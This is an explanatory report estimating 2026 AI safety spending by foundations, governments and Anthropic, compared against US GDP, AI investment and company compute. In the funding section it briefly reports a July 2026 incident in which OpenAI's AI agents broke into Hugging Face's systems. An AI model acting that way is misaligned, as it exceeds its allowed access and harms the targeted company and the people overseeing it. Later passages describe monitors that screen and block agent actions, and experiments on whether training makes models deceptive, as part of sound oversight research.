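# What AI safety work costs, and proposals to spend a share of GDP on it

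## What counts as AI safety spending, and the budgets it is measured against

AI safety work is research, testing, monitoring and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm nobody intended. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for some of it. Some economists and AI researchers think they should pay for much more, and several have proposed amounts. Some of these proposals are for a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, estimates that at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified. Other proposals are for a share of what AI companies spend on research, or of the computing capacity they use.

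Proposals for larger sums are usually motivated by existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance near zero has little reason to spend whole percentages of national output on it, though they may still want to fund work on more ordinary harms. Much of the disagreement over how much to spend is therefore disagreement over the risk. The rest comes from what people count as safety spending and which budget they compare it with. For example, a billion dollars a year is a few thousandths of a percent of US GDP, but several percent of what a leading AI company spends on computing.

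### Which work counts

Most lists of AI safety work include the same six items. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations how it arrives at its output. Evaluations are tests, usually before release, of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, or tends to misbehave. Once a model is in use, people and other programs monitor it for misuse by customers and for actions nobody authorised. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, and keeps the model inside its test environment. Policy work covers drafting standards and laws, and the public bodies that apply them.

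There is no clear line between AI safety spending and other spending. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has one chapter on the technical problems of AI safety and another on making safety a universal practice backed by law. Most counts would include both. The foreword also mentions security specialists who directed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A strict count would exclude that work because it is safety work done with AI, and it protects people from human attackers as much as from AI systems.

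Some of the cost of ordinary model development is harder to classify, such as the cost of training a model to follow instructions. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, until it reliably does what users ask. This is alignment in the plain sense of the word, and a model that ignored its instructions would be hard to call safe. But this training also makes the model something customers will pay for, so a company with no interest in safety would still do it.

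Suppose such a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $300 million on interpretability, evaluations and similar work, and $1.2 billion on instruction training. The same spending puts safety at 3 percent of research if its accountants leave out the training, 15 percent if they include all of it, and 9 percent if they count half because the motive was mixed.

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, and the company has some incentive to describe them generously, so the test of motive suggested by "meant to stop" in the definition above is hard to apply. A better test for a funder, who wants to know if new money adds anything, is whether the company would have done the work anyway. That test would exclude most instruction training, but it is also hard to apply. Interpretability research, for example, can help engineers find out why a model performs badly, which is commercially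 useful. Researchers call a gain in what models can do as a result of safety work a capability spillover. A larger spillover weakens the case for counting the whole cost as safety spending.

Adding up spending across organisations can introduce errors. A foundation's grant to a research group appears in both the foundation's giving and the group's budget, so a careless total counts it twice. The costs of joint work can also be split across budgets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. The evaluators' salaries might then appear in one budget, and the staff time and computing they use in another.

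### Money, compute and delay

Money paid out is the simplest cost to count: salaries, grants, contracts, rent. Most published totals for governments and foundations consist of it.

Companies use compute, or processing capacity, to train, test and run models. If a company has already rented a thousand chips, moving them from training its next model to testing its current one does not change its bill, but it gives up the training they would have done. The chips' rental price is a rough guide to the value of that training. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, noted that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May 2026. Anthropic had by then agreed to pay the rival developer xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of a second. If a company cannot get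 more chips soon enough at any price, the rental price understates what it gives up by diverting the ones it has.

Delay is the hardest cost to see because nobody bills for it. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or about $2.7 billion a month. If the company held a new model back for a month of extra tests, it would lose only the revenue the new model would have added, since customers would go on paying for the old models. If the new model raised revenue by a tenth, the month would cost roughly $270 million, and more if some customers left for a competitor and stayed there.

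The losses from safety work are different for a country than for a company. National output doesn't fall when revenue moves from one company to another, but patients are worse off if a medical discovery arrives a month late. Neither effect appears in a safety budget. AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the whole burden of building or running a system safely, including extra cost, delay and lost performance. A company could spend very little on safety staff and still bear a large safety tax by holding back releases, and the reverse is also possible.

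### Pricing a risk, and pricing the next dollar

Governments decide how much a reduction in risk is worth using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call the most that people would pay for such a reduction their willingness to pay. The same arithmetic produces very large sums when everyone faces a risk. For roughly 340 million Americans, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death comes to 34,000 expected deaths, so removing it would be worth about $340 billion, or $1,000 per person. It is debatable whether a method based on small, separate risks still holds when everyone would die together. The calculation also doesn't show whether any amount of spending could remove the risk.

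That depends on returns, and the average return can mislead. Suppose the first $100 million a field receives pays for ten useful results and the next $100 million pays for two. The average cost is about $17 million a result, but the last two cost $50 million each, which is the figure that matters to a funder thinking of adding more. Economists call what the next dollar achieves the marginal return. It often falls as a field grows, particularly if money arrives faster than the field can train people to use it, a limit known as absorptive capacity. It can also rise for a while. If researchers have ideas but no chips to test them on, the next dollar may achieve more than the average dollar did.

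### The denominators

US GDP ran at $33.01 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary of official data by Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. One percent of that is about $330 billion. The official estimate of the quarter's growth, before adjusting for inflation, has since risen from an annual rate of 5.6 percent to 6.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The revision adds roughly $50 billion to GDP, too little to matter here. A year earlier, GDP was $31.18 trillion and 1 percent was a little over $310 billion, a figure that still suits calculations based on 2025 data. A spending target of 1 percent of GDP would have grown by about $18 billion over that year without anyone revising it.

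There is no single agreed figure for AI capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together forecast capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the total could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included. These figures cover the companies' whole capital budgets, including spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI, but omit investment by private AI companies and by firms in Asia.

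Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs tried to correct for all this. They took each large cloud company's capital spending, subtracted what it had spent in 2022, and counted the rest as AI spending. Then they added spending by private and foreign companies, and used the locations of announced projects to estimate how much was being built in the United States. Their estimate, in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), is about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. The bank concedes that several of its assumptions are hard to verify, but it is somewhat reassuring that two other methods, one of them based on government and trade data, gave nearly the same totals.

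The $581 billion is 1.8 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI gives 3 percent because it divides worldwide spending by US GDP. The lower figure is the right comparison for a national target. Goldman Sachs expects the 1.8 percent share to reach 2.8 percent by 2028, so a safety budget tied to AI investment would grow much faster than one tied to GDP.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a university institute, gives two smaller totals. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. That averages $1.7 billion a year for AI of every kind, though recent years may well have been above the average.

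A company's safety spending can be measured against its research budget, its research compute, or its total compute. The research budget covers salaries, data, and the computing used for experiments and training runs. Research compute is that computing alone, while total compute also includes the chips that answer customers' requests. Anthropic estimates that safety work uses about 6 percent of its research compute. If half of a company's chips did research, 6 percent of research compute would be only 3 percent of total compute. A share of research compute may also entirely leave out the monitoring of models that customers are using, because that monitoring uses chips on the customer side of the business.

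Usable figures for total compute spending are available for two companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, which took the number from the company's share-offering documents. Epoch AI cites earlier reports of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, which add up to nearly the same total. Doubling the half-year figure gives $17.9 billion, which is surely too low for all of 2026 because spending is growing so quickly. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 45 years of spending at the first-half rate. The company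 would pay this over many years, so an annual figure should not be divided by it.

Here is $1 billion a year as a share of each.

| Denominator | Size | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | $33.0 trillion | 0.003% |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026 forecast | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Capital spending of five technology companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 0.12% |
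| Capital spending of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.14% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 forecast | $581 billion | 0.17% |
| Private AI investment in the United States, 2025 | $285.9 billion | 0.35% |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic's total compute, first half of 2026 doubled | $17.9 billion | 5.6% |
| US government AI contracts and grants, yearly average 2013–2024 | $1.7 billion | 59% |

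Research compute is only part of total compute, so $1 billion must be more than 2 percent of OpenAI's research compute and, at the first-half rate, more than 5.6 percent of Anthropic's. A research budget could be larger or smaller than total compute spending, since it includes salaries but leaves out the chips that serve customers.

The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, whose capital spending built the data centres. Not all of that spending serves the most advanced models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers of such models used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with much of the rest going to uses such as choosing advertisements and posts on social media. Anyone who wants safety spending to keep pace with the most capable systems therefore has a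 reason to measure it against the developers' own compute. But outsiders have to piece those figures together from testimony, press reports and share-offering documents, while GDP is published every quarter.

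## What governments and foundations spend on AI safety

Foundations and governments are on course to spend between about $1.0 billion and $2.0 billion on AI safety work in 2026, two to three times as much as in 2025. More than half of the money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The range is wide mainly because foundations publish how much they have promised rather than how much has been spent. They also give money to each other, so some money appears in more than one funder's figures.

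### The largest funder

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so only part of its budget goes to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion to these areas in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

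A second count, the sum of 226 grants that two of the foundation's funds list publicly, gives about $400 million for 2025. One of those funds covers all global catastrophic risks, so the sum may include grants unrelated to AI. But the foundation's description of its $351 million doesn't mention policy work, which belongs in a total for AI safety. The difference between the two counts is small compared with the growth since 2025.

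The foundation's totals are for commitments, which can cover several years of work. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, but the full amount counts towards the foundation's commitments in the year of the grant. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which can hardly spend that much in its first few months.

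Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving would give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. Roughly half of that is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Another $1 billion for AI safety would use up the rest, but the foundation has also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity this year. Either the $2 billion figure was already out of date when Smith reported it, or the foundation will pay some of its 2026 commitments in later years.

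A rough correction is to assume grantees spend each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next. Their 2026 spending is then half of $1 billion plus half of $351 million, or about $675 million. Spreading the money over three years would give about $505 million, but the average grant in 2025 was under $2 million, and small grants probably don't last as long as those to Redwood and Epoch AI.

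Even $675 million may overstate how much more work is getting done. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more compute and higher salaries so that they can compete with AI companies for staff. More compute should allow more experiments, but raising a researcher's pay by half to keep them increases an organisation's budget without necessarily increasing the amount of research.

### The other foundations

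Figures for the other funders are mostly best guesses from grant lists, public posts and job advertisements.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
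| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | $3 million |
| Sum, before removing duplicates | $554 million | $1,793 million |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The running total on its website rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives an estimate of about $350 million a year, which is too high if a few very large gifts fell in the first half of 2026.

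The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to TNW, it plans to spend at least $1 billion on all its causes in 2026. It had announced about $130 million of grants by the summer. The $250 million in the table is a guess based on those two numbers. It is probably too high for AI safety alone, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

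Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, said in a job advertisement that it planned to donate $100 million. It also gives to animal welfare, so some of that may not go to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give between $20 million and $40 million, and the table uses the midpoint. The entries for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund assume no change from 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's figure is a yearly average of the $30 million it says it raised over three years, because it has not disclosed how much it has paid out.

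Some funders are missing altogether. One is Astralis Foundation, whose *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals for about $10 million in grants on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

The spending counted here excludes investment in AI safety startups and political campaign money. Investors have put about $268 million into startups that sell safety tools and services, but they expect a profit. Campaign money is growing, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* a few weeks before the midterm elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a campaign group that favours AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Such donations may change the law by helping candidates win, but they don't directly fund the work of drafting or applying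 laws.

### Where the same dollar appears twice

Suppose Coefficient Giving grants $1 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making small grants, and BlueDot passes it all on to ten researchers. Both funders accurately report giving away $1 million, so a table of funders shows a total of $2 million, although the researchers received only $1 million between them.

Adding up several rows of the table above could count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, an online platform where donors can pick projects. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, got its first money from funders including Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all three of which are also sources of the money in other rows. Astralis Foundation is working with Macroscopic Ventures on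 its $10 million call, so adding a row for Astralis might count some of Macroscopic's money again.

These overlaps involve little money. Lightcone Commons and the four smallest funders account for $43 million of the $1,793 million expected in 2026, so removing all five would lower the total by less than 3 percent.

Overlap among the largest funders could matter more. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million across all causes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Longview also directs other people's money. If a donor took Longview's advice and then gave through one of Coefficient's funds, both organisations could reasonably report the gift. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. If both organisations counted a quarter of Longview's expected $350 million, the combined total would be almost $90 million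 too high.

### Public money

In October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending that included four security programmes. It gave no total for them, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added them up. The dollar figures below use a rate of $134 million to £100 million, as implied by Moon's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

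| Programme | Pounds | Dollars | AI safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, additional funding | £120 million | $161 million | Yes |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | $221 million | Mostly not |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | $94 million | No |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | $80 million | No |
| Sum | £415 million | $556 million | |

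The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests new AI systems, studies their risks and develops technical standards, all of which is AI safety work. The two cyber programmes will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure and strengthen its defences, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Like Anthropic's search for software flaws, these programmes fall outside a strict count of AI safety work.

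The biosecurity money is harder to classify. Of the £165 million, £100 million will set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will first work to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is setting it up partly because AI could make it easier to create a biological weapon, so a broad definition of AI safety might include some of the cost. But faster vaccine development would be just as useful against a natural epidemic, and the lab's scientists will not be making any AI model safer.

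OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more in compute, credits for using their models, special access and technical help, rather than cash. A credit worth £1 to the lab may cost the company much less than £1 to provide. Adding the full £200 million to the four programmes would bring the total to £615 million, about five times the £120 million that clearly pays for AI safety.

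HM Treasury did not say what period the £120 million ($161 million) covers. The institute seems more likely to spend it over three years than in one, which would be about $54 million a year. The first of those years might well be 2027.

The institute already had funding, with announcements since its founding in 2023 totaling about $159 million. Similar multi-year sums elsewhere include $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia, about $150 million in total. Spread over three or four years, all of these sums, including the institute's, come to between $77 million and $103 million a year. Philanthropic funding is now many times larger.

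This account omits two important public bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government, and the European Union's AI Office, which applies the EU's AI law to general-purpose models. Both are part of much larger agencies, so their safety spending is hard to separate from the rest. If together they spent $100 million a year on safety, the high total for 2026 would be about 5 percent larger.

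Keeping staff may be a bigger problem for public bodies than funding. Berger told Smith that the American and British institutes have had trouble doing so. He was explaining why philanthropists should do the work, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible given what AI companies pay.

### Weiss-Blatt's map, and the argument over who pays

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of existential risk from AI and their donors. Her October 2026 map shows a total of about $2.9 billion, nearly 50% more than this report's high estimate for 2026. The two figures measure different things, because hers combines past grants, transfers and projections of future giving.

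A hypothetical foundation gave $10 million in each of the past three years and plans to give the same amount next year. Last year it sent half of its money through a second fund, which passed it on. Adding the past grants, the transfer and the planned grants gives $45 million, although the foundation never spends more than $10 million in a year. Such a total can still give an idea of how much a group of donors has put into a cause and plans to put in, which is closer to Weiss-Blatt's purpose, but it should not be divided by one year's GDP.

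Her criticism is about where the money comes from. When her total stood at just over $1 billion, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported her view that a small circle of donors had built an "inflated ecosystem". She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She considered the movement top-down rather than grassroots. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further, claiming that the money had paid for a worldwide propaganda campaign. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

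Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, replied that AI has enormous potential for science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. This doesn't really answer the point about concentration. Matthew Adelstein came closer to answering it. He is a student who writes about effective altruism, the charitable movement many of the donors belong to. He told Roytburg that the hundreds of groups on the map are more fragmented than the critics suggest, and that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people worry about it.

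Weiss-Blatt is largely right that funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the philanthropic money listed above for 2025, and should supply about 56 percent in 2026. Tallinn backs two of the other funders. But funding would also be concentrated if a few donors had taken up a neglected problem early, so the concentration is weak evidence about whether the problem is real. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, defends the people who warn about AI but accepts that many of the groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. He adds that industry insiders with motives of their own are promoting the attacks on them.

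Berger told Smith that philanthropy has a role because governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. One recent example followed a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger said that infrastructure of this kind would clearly not exist without philanthropic support.

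Future donors may have a closer tie to the industry than Moskovitz does. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold philanthropic assets of about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes, and a few percent of that $37 billion would double the AI safety budget. Most of this wealth is shares in the companies that safety researchers examine, so, as TNW pointed out, a fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for outside scrutiny.

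In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted guessed that the chance was more than 10 percent. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI as well. If so, these older funders might have to cut back at the same time as the new ones.

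### The annual total

The low column below shows what grantees and public bodies probably spend in 2026, excluding every funder that may be passing on someone else's money. The high column shows what funders plan to spend, without adjustment. Neither includes government safety work in China, Japan or Singapore, or donors who give privately, so the true total could be higher than the high figure.

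| Source of money | Low, $ million | High, $ million | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 675 | 1,000 | Low spreads grants over two years |
| Longview Philanthropy | 177 | 350 | Low stops at June |
| OpenAI Foundation | 33 | 250 | Low takes a quarter of the grants announced by summer |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Low repeats 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 40 | Ends of the planned range |
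| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Low repeats 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Possible double counting |
| Four smallest funders | 0 | 23 | Possible double counting |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 10 | Possible double counting |
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier funding | 40 | 53 | Spread over four years or three |
| UK AI Security Institute, new funding | 0 | 54 | Low assumes a start in 2027 |
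| ARIA, Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation | 38 | 50 | Spread over four years or three |
| Total | 1,023 | 1,970 | |
| Share of US GDP | 0.003% | 0.006% | |

Counting a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is arbitrary. Model safety is one of four subjects in its resilience programme, and nothing suggests that the four get equal amounts. Counting the whole $130 million would raise the low total by about a tenth. The choice of how to count Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants affects the totals more than any other in the table.

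The same two methods give about $470 million and $660 million for 2025, or 0.0015 to 0.002 percent of that year's US GDP. Some of the money comes from foreign governments. Excluding it lowers the high figure for 2026 from 0.0060 to 0.0055 percent of US GDP. Spending 1 percent of GDP would take about 170 times the high 2026 total, or more than 320 times the low one.

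## Anthropic's figure: 6 percent of research compute

The budgets of governments and foundations leave out the safety work that AI companies do on their own models. Anthropic reported that it used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It gave no dollar amount, but combining the 6 percent with figures from its share prospectus gives roughly $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion for 2026, excluding salaries. That is at least as much as the low estimate for all government and foundation spending this year.

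### How Anthropic arrived at 6 percent

Anthropic published the figure on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks compute partly because it is one of the easier inputs to verify, and so could help to enforce a slowdown. Enforcement would depend mainly on knowing how much compute goes to capability research, which makes models more able, so a rough figure for safety is good enough.

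Anthropic had no existing accounts to draw on because it runs its chips as a single pool and plans their total use, without assessing each job separately. The 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels for one week of work, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

Anthropic left the chips that serve customers out of the denominator and some safety work out of the numerator. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because of these two omissions from the numerator.

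Anyone sorting this work has to decide how to classify projects that mix safety and capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some safety work as capability research than the reverse, because a company under a limit could evade it by relabeling capability projects as safety work. Anthropic also tends to count mixed work as capability research. This makes sense for limiting capability research, but it understates safety spending.

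Counting the classifiers could make a large difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of what a company might disclose, with 64 percent of all compute going to capability research, 4 percent to other research such as safety, and another 4 percent to classifiers. The safety share of research compute in the example is 4 out of 68, or 5.9 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's. Including the classifiers would double the compute used for safety. The example isn't evidence about Anthropic's classifiers, but 4 percent of a large company's compute costs a lot of money.

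News reports of the disclosure also give a second figure, 12 percent, but differ on what it measures. IT之家 reports it as the safety share of research done by AI systems themselves, which would be double the share in research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would make it unrelated to safety. Both give the 6 percent figure, and the estimates below use only that.

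Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so a small share of compute need not mean a small effort. This is true but explains less than it seems to, because most research compute doesn't go on training the models that a company releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. If Anthropic's split were similar, leaving out the final runs would raise its safety share from 6 percent to only 6.7 percent. It is better to compare safety experiments with capability experiments, and there is no obvious reason why a safety experiment should always need less compute.

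### Which safety work needs chips

Some safety researchers need little more than a salary and a laptop, such as theorists who try to prove that a training method will or won't produce a certain kind of behaviour, and people who draft standards and laws. Designing an evaluation is also mostly skilled labour. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company needs biologists to write the questions, decide which answers would be dangerous, and check that the test measures what it should.

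Running the finished test takes a lot of compute if the model has to work on each task for hours. Automated testing takes even more, because one model invents situations, a second responds and a third grades the responses, perhaps many thousands of times. Large-scale interpretability work uses compute to record a model's internal activity while it processes huge amounts of text, and then to train another network to find patterns in the recordings. Training experiments probably use the most compute. To find out whether some feature of training makes a model deceptive, researchers may have to train several versions that differ only in that feature. Small models need less compute, but the results may not hold for large ones.

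At the price Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, an H100 chip costs at most about $50,000 a year, so an experiment that uses 1,000 chips for a month would cost about $4 million. Suppose a team of five researchers costs $500,000 per person, or $2.5 million a year in total. If they do theory, salaries are nearly the whole budget. If they run three of these experiments in a year, chips are more than four fifths of it. The researchers would work the same hours in both cases, but they would noticeably affect a figure like Anthropic's, which measures compute, only if they ran the experiments.

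Of all safety work, monitoring has the costs most heavily weighted toward compute. In August 2026, according to IT之家, a system at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about 1 in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only the 50 or so most serious reach a person. A handful of staff could read 50 transcripts a week, so nearly all of the running cost must be compute. If Anthropic classes these monitors with its safety classifiers, none of that compute is in the 6 percent.

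Compute is the largest cost for AI companies as a whole. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers three companies, and each spends more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026. The percentages below come from Epoch AI's dollar figures.

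| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

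The Chinese figures come from share-offering documents. Epoch AI estimated the Anthropic column from press reports and calls it somewhat speculative, but it has been consistent with Anthropic's disclosures so far. The column implies that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. The company has since disclosed that it spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the $2.0 billion for the previous quarter and the $3.4 billion for the following one.

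The mix of salaries and chips also affects how quickly safety work can put new money to use, because a company can move chips between projects within days but may need years to train a good researcher.

### From 6 percent to dollars

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives one total for compute and infrastructure spending, with no separate figure for research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that the total was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year and that an amendment on 2 November added a third-quarter figure of $9.863 billion. The nine-month total of $18.81 billion exceeds the full-year estimate of $17.9 billion obtained by doubling the first-half figure.

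The fourth-quarter figures are guesses. The low estimate below assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third. The high estimate uses the growth rate in Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Fourfold growth in a year is about 41 percent a quarter, which would bring the fourth quarter to $13.95 billion. A 41 percent increase would still be smaller than the 77 percent increase from the second quarter to the third.

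The next step is to estimate how much of the total went to research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers used at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The remaining 73 percent or more covered research and model development, but also free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. The research share could therefore be lower than 73 percent, or a little higher, since 27 percent is a ceiling for paying customers. The high estimate uses 73 percent, and the low one uses the 60 percent that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025.

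| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | $18.81 billion | $18.81 billion |
| Fourth quarter, assumed | $9.86 billion | $13.95 billion |
| Whole year | $28.67 billion | $32.76 billion |
| Share used for research | 60% | 73% |
| Research compute | $17.2 billion | $23.9 billion |
| Safety, at 6 percent of research compute | $1.03 billion | $1.43 billion |

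The result is 0.003 to 0.004 percent of US GDP, and 3.6 to 4.4 percent of Anthropic's total compute. This estimate needs caution because it extrapolates from one week to a whole year. Anthropic's spending is growing so fast that the choice of period alone changes the result by more than a factor of two. With the 73 percent research share, doubling first-half spending gives $780 million a year for safety, while multiplying third-quarter spending by four gives $1.73 billion. Using the actual nine-month total removes most of this error.

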